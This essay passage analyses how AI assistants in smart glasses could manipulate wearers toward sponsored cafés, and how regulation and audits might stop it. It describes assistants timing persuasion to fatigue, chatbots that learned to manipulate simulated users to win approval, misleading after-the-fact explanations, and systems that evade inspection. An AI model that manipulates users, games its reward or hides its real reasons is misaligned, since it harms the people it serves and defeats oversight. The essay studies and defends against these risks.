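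Meta stores recordings and transcripts from its glasses by default to improve its products (Meta, *AI GLASSES LEGAL*). In September, it announced an opt-out from AI training on the glasses' visual data (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). The same setting affects whether workers can review a wearer's pictures (Bell, 2026, *How to stop Meta training its AI models*). Contract workers in Kenya reportedly saw footage of people undressed, and more than 70 people have sued over workers viewing their private pictures. The setting covers only pictures, so wearers have to delete their voice recordings separately (Komando, 2026, *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*).

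Defaults seem to work better than other nudges, partly because wearers seldom change them. Storage that is off until the wearer turns it on would probably protect more people than an opt-out would. Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, have asked Meta what happens to images of bystanders, who never see the settings. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that the senators wanted answers by 25 November.

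Processing data on the device would go further than deleting it, because the company would never receive it. This should also slow the loop a great deal, since a company learns much faster from pooled data than from one wearer's reactions. But the models are still too demanding for the chips in glasses. Google's Private AI Compute, a hardened cloud system for private data, hasn't reached the glasses yet, according to Pogorelec.

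Local processing can also fail to prevent manipulation. A company can send a sponsor's instructions to the device and have a local model carry them out without any data leaving the device. It can also use federated learning, in which each device improves its own copy of a model and sends back only the changes. The company then never receives a record of anyone's day, but still learns from all its wearers that people are more likely to agree to suggestions when they are tired.

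### Limits on inferring emotion

A ban on inferring emotion would prevent an assistant from timing its persuasion to the wearer's mood. Experiments on emotion recognition suggest this would remove a fairly weak tool, since software often misreads both faces and voices. The ban might become more valuable if the sensors improve.

A company could get round the ban on emotion detection without meaning to. A system trained on accepted suggestions may learn that people who walk slowly after 6 pm accept more of them, and it can use this pattern without labelling anyone as sad or tired. An inspector looking for an emotion detector in the software would find nothing. A ban can also prevent useful protection, because a company has to detect grief to keep ads away from grieving people. It may be better to restrict how companies use such information, letting them use signs of distress to withhold a paid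 suggestion but never to trigger or time one.

### Who chooses the objective

Builders of habit assistants want the wearer to set the goal. Rosenberg wants the assistant to reveal any goal set by someone else. In a VentureBeat essay, he argues that an agent trying to sell someone a car or win her vote should have to say so at the start. A settings page could combine the two ideas by listing the goals the assistant is serving, who set each one and who pays for it, with a switch beside each.

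A page listing the assistant's goals would have to be specific to be useful. "Help you discover places you'll love" could describe almost any sponsorship deal. A goal like "suggest somewhere to sit if I've walked for more than an hour" leaves less room for steering, but few people want to write dozens of these. The company will also have aims of its own, such as keeping people subscribed, that it might not think it needs to list.

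A duty of loyalty would address gaps like these by requiring the company to put the wearer's interests ahead of its own when the two conflict, much as a lawyer must for a client. The American law professor Jack Balkin has argued for treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. Under a strict version, the assistant couldn't recommend a café that pays the company over a better one, even if it labelled the recommendation as paid.

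Evidence from finance suggests that such duties can improve advice. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in American states that do and don't impose a fiduciary duty on brokers. The duty raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. However, a court can compare the returns on two annuities but has no similar way to compare two cafés.

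Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company that depends on targeted advertising would owe loyalty to both its users and its shareholders. They doubt that a legal duty could reconcile the two while the business model stays the same. If they are right, the duty would be easiest to enforce against companies that don't need it much. A simpler rule would forbid companies from letting any payment influence an assistant's advice, which would cost them revenue but give inspectors something definite to look for.

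### Labels, caps and logs

Sponsor labels on a screen barely reduced persuasion in the book experiment, so a spoken label has to do more than repeat the word "sponsored". A fuller disclosure might say, "Café Luna paid for this. Two cafés nearby didn't." This takes under four seconds at a normal speaking pace and, unlike the labels in the book experiment, tells the wearer that she has alternatives. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works in an earpiece. She may stop noticing the disclosure after hearing it fifty times. It also wouldn't tell her if the assistant had waited until she was tired to make the suggestion.

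A cap on unrequested prompts protects the wearer's attention as well as her choices. Google advises developers not to overwhelm the user but gives no numerical limit. AiGet's wearers tolerated a prompt every 48 seconds, so companies probably can't rely on complaints to keep the number down.

Suppose a regulator cuts an assistant's prompts from ten a day to two. Finding a ten-point difference between two tactics would then take 256 days with one wearer instead of 51, but with 100,000 wearers it would still take less than four minutes. The cap hinders learning about individuals much more than learning about people in general. It could also backfire by making each prompt more valuable, because the company might then sell both daily slots to sponsors and drop useful reminders, such as one about a dentist appointment. A separate cap on paid prompts, which could be zero, would avoid this.

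A log would let the wearer look back at what the assistant said and why. If the assistant suggested a café, a useful entry would record the time, the signals that triggered the suggestion, the goal it served, the other cafés the software considered, and any payment for recommending that one. The list of rejected options is especially important because the wearer can't otherwise notice what the assistant left out.

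The recorded reasons also have to be the real ones. If a language model writes the explanation afterwards, it may give a plausible reason, such as "you like quiet places", when the payment decided the recommendation. The ranking software should instead save the scores it used at the time. This log would be a sensitive record of the wearer's day, and few wearers would read it every evening. Its main readers would be auditors, journalists and a few suspicious customers, but their scrutiny may be enough to deter a company from cheating.

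### Rosenberg's ban on learning to persuade

Rosenberg's main remedy targets the last step. In the VentureBeat essay, he proposes banning agents from forming feedback loops in which they analyse people's reactions and repeatedly adjust their tactics to become more persuasive. In an earlier essay for CEPA, a think tank, he argued that regulators should at least stop AI systems from using "real-time human feedback for persuasive purposes". He would also deny agents any personal data they could use to sway someone.

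The rule on data is too broad as it stands, because almost any data can help sway a person. An assistant needs the wearer's location to give directions, but it can use the same location to choose which café to promote. The rule also seems less urgent than the ban on loops, because personal data added little to persuasion in the written trials.

The ban on loops addresses the cause of the danger more directly, but it is hard to draw the line. Nearly every helpful assistant adapts to reactions. If the wearer frowns at an explanation, a good assistant tries a simpler one. These examples show where the difficulty lies:

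| What happens | What the system adapts | Whose aim it serves | Is it learning to persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misses a turn, and the directions change | The route | Hers | No |
| She calls a café too expensive, and the assistant finds a cheaper one | The offer | Hers | No |
| She calls a café too expensive, and the assistant argues that it is worth the money | The argument | The café's | Yes |
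| A habit coach learns which words stop her from buying soda | The argument | Hers | Yes, at her request |
| The assistant learns to wait until she is tired | The timing | The company's, which rewards accepted suggestions | Yes |

A total ban would outlaw the habit coach as well as the café's sales pitch, and probably the later versions of HeartSteps. If the ban covered only feedback in real time, a company could still collect reactions all day, retrain the model overnight and release a more persuasive version in the morning. That would exempt the more dangerous case, because pooled learning is faster. But a ban on all training on human reactions would cover nearly every chatbot, because developers routinely train models on people's ratings of their answers.

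A narrower rule would forbid an assistant from using people's reactions to get better at pursuing an aim that the wearer didn't set. It would allow the habit coach but not the café's pitch, and the company could still fix answers that wearers found confusing. Enforcing the rule depends on finding out what the system is really pursuing, so an inspector would need several kinds of evidence.

### How an inspector could tell

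The inspector could start with the training objective and the figures that managers use to decide which version to release. If a version ships because it raised sponsors' sales, the problem is easy to identify. But the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate simulated users just to get a thumbs-up. On paper, that objective would have looked like an attempt to satisfy customers, and an inspector who read only the paperwork would have missed the manipulation.

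She could then test how the assistant handles refusals. Her team would play it several hundred recorded or simulated conversations in which someone turns down a suggestion, and count how often it suggests something else and how often it makes a new argument for the same suggestion. The comparison between sponsored and ordinary cafés matters most. An assistant that accepts a "no" about ordinary cafés but argues about sponsored ones is plainly selling. If it argues about both, it may just be badly designed, or it may be correcting a mistake, such as a user's false belief that a café has no decaf.

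A third test would compare the current assistant with an unchanged copy from three months earlier. Suppose wearers followed 20 of every 100 suggestions from the old version and, when asked the next day, were glad they had followed 16 of them. They follow 26 from the new version. If they are glad they followed 22, the assistant has become better at finding things they want. But if that number is still 16, the assistant has become better at getting them to say yes, and the number of suggestions they weren't glad they followed has risen from 4 to 10.

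These figures are invented. The book experiment also exposed a weakness in the test, since people can be content with something they were steered towards, particularly if they never learn about the alternatives. The inspector could reduce this problem by telling wearers who paid and what else was nearby before asking whether they were glad.

No single test separates persuasion from improvement in every case. Together, the tests would catch an assistant that argues harder for sponsors, and one whose wearers accept more of its suggestions without becoming more satisfied. They would have most trouble with a company that sincerely wants to be useful and also wants people to wear its glasses for longer, because the two aims usually coincide. Rosenberg's ban is therefore workable for sponsorship and political campaigning, where an outside aim leaves evidence in contracts and payments, but much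 less so for a company's general wish to keep its customers.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a law against manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

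A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets these bans. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Anyone assessing it should consider how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how many people it affects, and whether small effects add up. A system can count as manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, for example because it picked up the technique in training. That would cover an assistant that learned by itself to wait until people were tired. Ordinary persuasion remains legal, as do common advertising practices that comply with other laws.

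The paid café suggestion would probably be legal under Article 5. The hidden payment and the timing might well count as manipulative, and the woman might not have stopped otherwise, but buying a cup of coffee isn't significant harm. Tiredness isn't one of the vulnerabilities the article lists, either. The result could change if the assistant kept sending a compulsive gambler to a betting shop, or if many small purchases put someone in debt.

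The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Elsewhere, companies may infer emotions from biometric data such as a voice or a face if they tell the people concerned. The Act also treats such systems as high-risk, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the resulting duties to December 2027. The Act's preamble does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. In the café example, software that detects yawning and slow walking therefore isn't recognising emotion in the legal sense, so a company could use it on her without triggering these rules.

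The Omnibus kept the duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, which has applied since August 2026. It gave makers of existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, sound and pictures. Neither duty would help the wearer, who already knows that her glasses contain an AI and can't hear a mark that only software can detect. The Act's transparency article doesn't require an assistant to reveal who is paying for its advice.

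Ordinary consumer law is more useful here. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to hide the commercial intent of what they tell consumers if this is likely to change a "transactional decision". It does not require significant harm. In 2013, in a case about a discounted laptop, the EU's Court of Justice held that deciding to enter a shop counts as such a decision. The café that secretly pays for the suggestion and the company that passes it on would therefore probably both be breaking the law as soon as the woman decided to go in.

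Saying "sponsored" aloud before a paid recommendation might cure the disclosure breach, but the assistant could still time the recommendation for when the user is tired. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the test for most practices is their effect on an average consumer who is reasonably observant. The directive's list of vulnerable groups covers infirmity, age and credulity, but doesn't mention fatigue. The EU Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. A regulator could use that ruling to argue that fatigue can too, but courts have not yet settled the question.

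The Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act to close gaps like this one. Its subjects include manipulative design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act can't protect people who wear AI glasses in December 2026.

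### American and Chinese law

The United States has no federal law against manipulation by AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which it defines as statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A recommendation that seems impartial but isn't fits this definition well. In its endorsement guides, the FTC asks for clear disclosure of payments and says spoken disclosures must be easy for ordinary people to hear and understand. An FTC staff lawyer wrote in a 2023 post that people should know when a commercial relationship leads an AI product to steer them towards something.

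The secret payment would probably be illegal in the United States too, and a clear spoken label would probably make it legal. The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. Regulators could use this rule against timing suggestions for when wearers are tired, but they would have to show that those wearers lost something, and the price of a coffee they enjoyed is weak evidence of that.

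State laws mostly concern whether people know they are talking to a machine. Since 2019, California has banned passing off a bot as human to sell something or win a vote. A newer California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk of suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. It exempts simple voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke emotional responses. An assistant in glasses that remembers its wearer's life and chats about it might lose that exemption, but the law still wouldn't forbid the café's payment. New York has a similar law on AI companions.

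Utah has gone further for mental-health chatbots. Since May 2025, they may advertise a product in conversation only if they identify the advertisement and disclose who sponsored it. The company also can't choose or customise ads for other products based on what someone tells the chatbot. If this second rule applied to all assistants, companies couldn't use what the assistants sense to target ads. As written, the law wouldn't cover the glasses in the café example unless they counted as a mental-health chatbot.

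China's rules are the broadest on paper. Interim measures on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and engage people in continuing emotional interaction, and forbid emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. Providers must also make clear that the user is talking to an AI. The measures might apply to a warm, talkative assistant that pretended to worry about the wearer's tired feet, but not to one that only named the café. However, China's advertising law separately requires that people be able to recognise an advertisement as one.

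Almost everywhere, then, the secret payment is the easiest part of the café story for a regulator to attack. The assistant's use of her tiredness is much harder to attack, although only an assistant that could sense her could have done that.

### An audit of the paid suggestion

To enforce any of these laws, regulators would need to know whether sponsorship changes what wearers do. Outsiders can sometimes learn what a device does by examining its software. In June 2026, Meta removed facial recognition code from its glasses' companion app days after researchers found it there, as Quintin and Alajaji (2026) recount in *VICTORY*. Later that month, MacRumors' *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026) reported that Meta said the feature wasn't in active development. That code was on people's phones, but a sponsor's instructions can stay on the company's servers,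 so an auditor needs access to those servers or has to test the assistant's effect from outside.

With the company's cooperation, the auditor can measure the effect by switching sponsorship on and off at random:

1. The auditor draws up a secret random schedule. For each wearer and each week, it sets sponsorship to "on" or "off".
2. In "on" weeks, the assistant works as usual. In "off" weeks, the software treats every payment as zero, both in ranking cafés and in deciding when to speak.
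3. The system logs every occasion on which the two settings would have led it to behave differently, including those on which one would have stayed silent.
4. The auditor compares how often wearers went into a sponsored café on those occasions.

Suppose that 20 percent of wearers go in with sponsorship off and 25 percent with it on. By the earlier rule of thumb for comparing two success rates, the number of choices needed in each arm is

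n ≈ 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 1,024

A company with millions of customers could collect that many choices in an afternoon. The auditor should ask for more, because choices by the same person tend to be similar. If each wearer contributes ten choices to one arm and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number required rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from about 1,025 to about 1,950.

The third step matters because sponsorship may change whether the assistant speaks. An auditor who looked only at spoken suggestions would compare different kinds of moments, since the sponsored version speaks when people are tired. Counting every walk past a café would make the comparison fair, but if the two settings differed on only one walk in five, the five-point effect would shrink to one point and the audit would need about 25,600 walks per arm. Logging when the settings differ keeps the comparison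 fair with a smaller sample.

The auditor could test whether the assistant exploits fatigue by comparing the effect of sponsorship on tired and rested wearers, using the system's own signals to identify who is tired. Detecting a five-point difference between the two effects takes about four times as many choices, or roughly 4,100 per arm if half of them come from tired wearers. A large company could still easily supply that many, and the results would give a regulator evidence about the part of the café story that the law handles worst.

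A dishonest company could defeat the switch by training its model on months of conversations that praised sponsors, because the model may go on favouring them after the payments drop to zero. The audit would then find no difference and wrongly clear the company. The auditor can guard against this by choosing some new sponsors at random from cafés that have never paid, as the book experiment did with its titles, and testing them from their first day. A company can also behave better when it knows it is being inspected, as Volkswagen did by programming its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. The schedule should therefore run on ordinary customers all year, with the auditor holding the key.

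A change in choices doesn't prove manipulation, because an honest advertisement can also bring people into a café. It would help to add a third arm in which the assistant makes the same sponsored suggestion at the same moment, but also says who paid for it and why it is speaking then. If 25 percent of wearers still went in, most of them were probably glad of the suggestion. If the figure fell back to 20 percent, the suggestion had worked only because wearers didn't know who had paid for it or why they were hearing it then.
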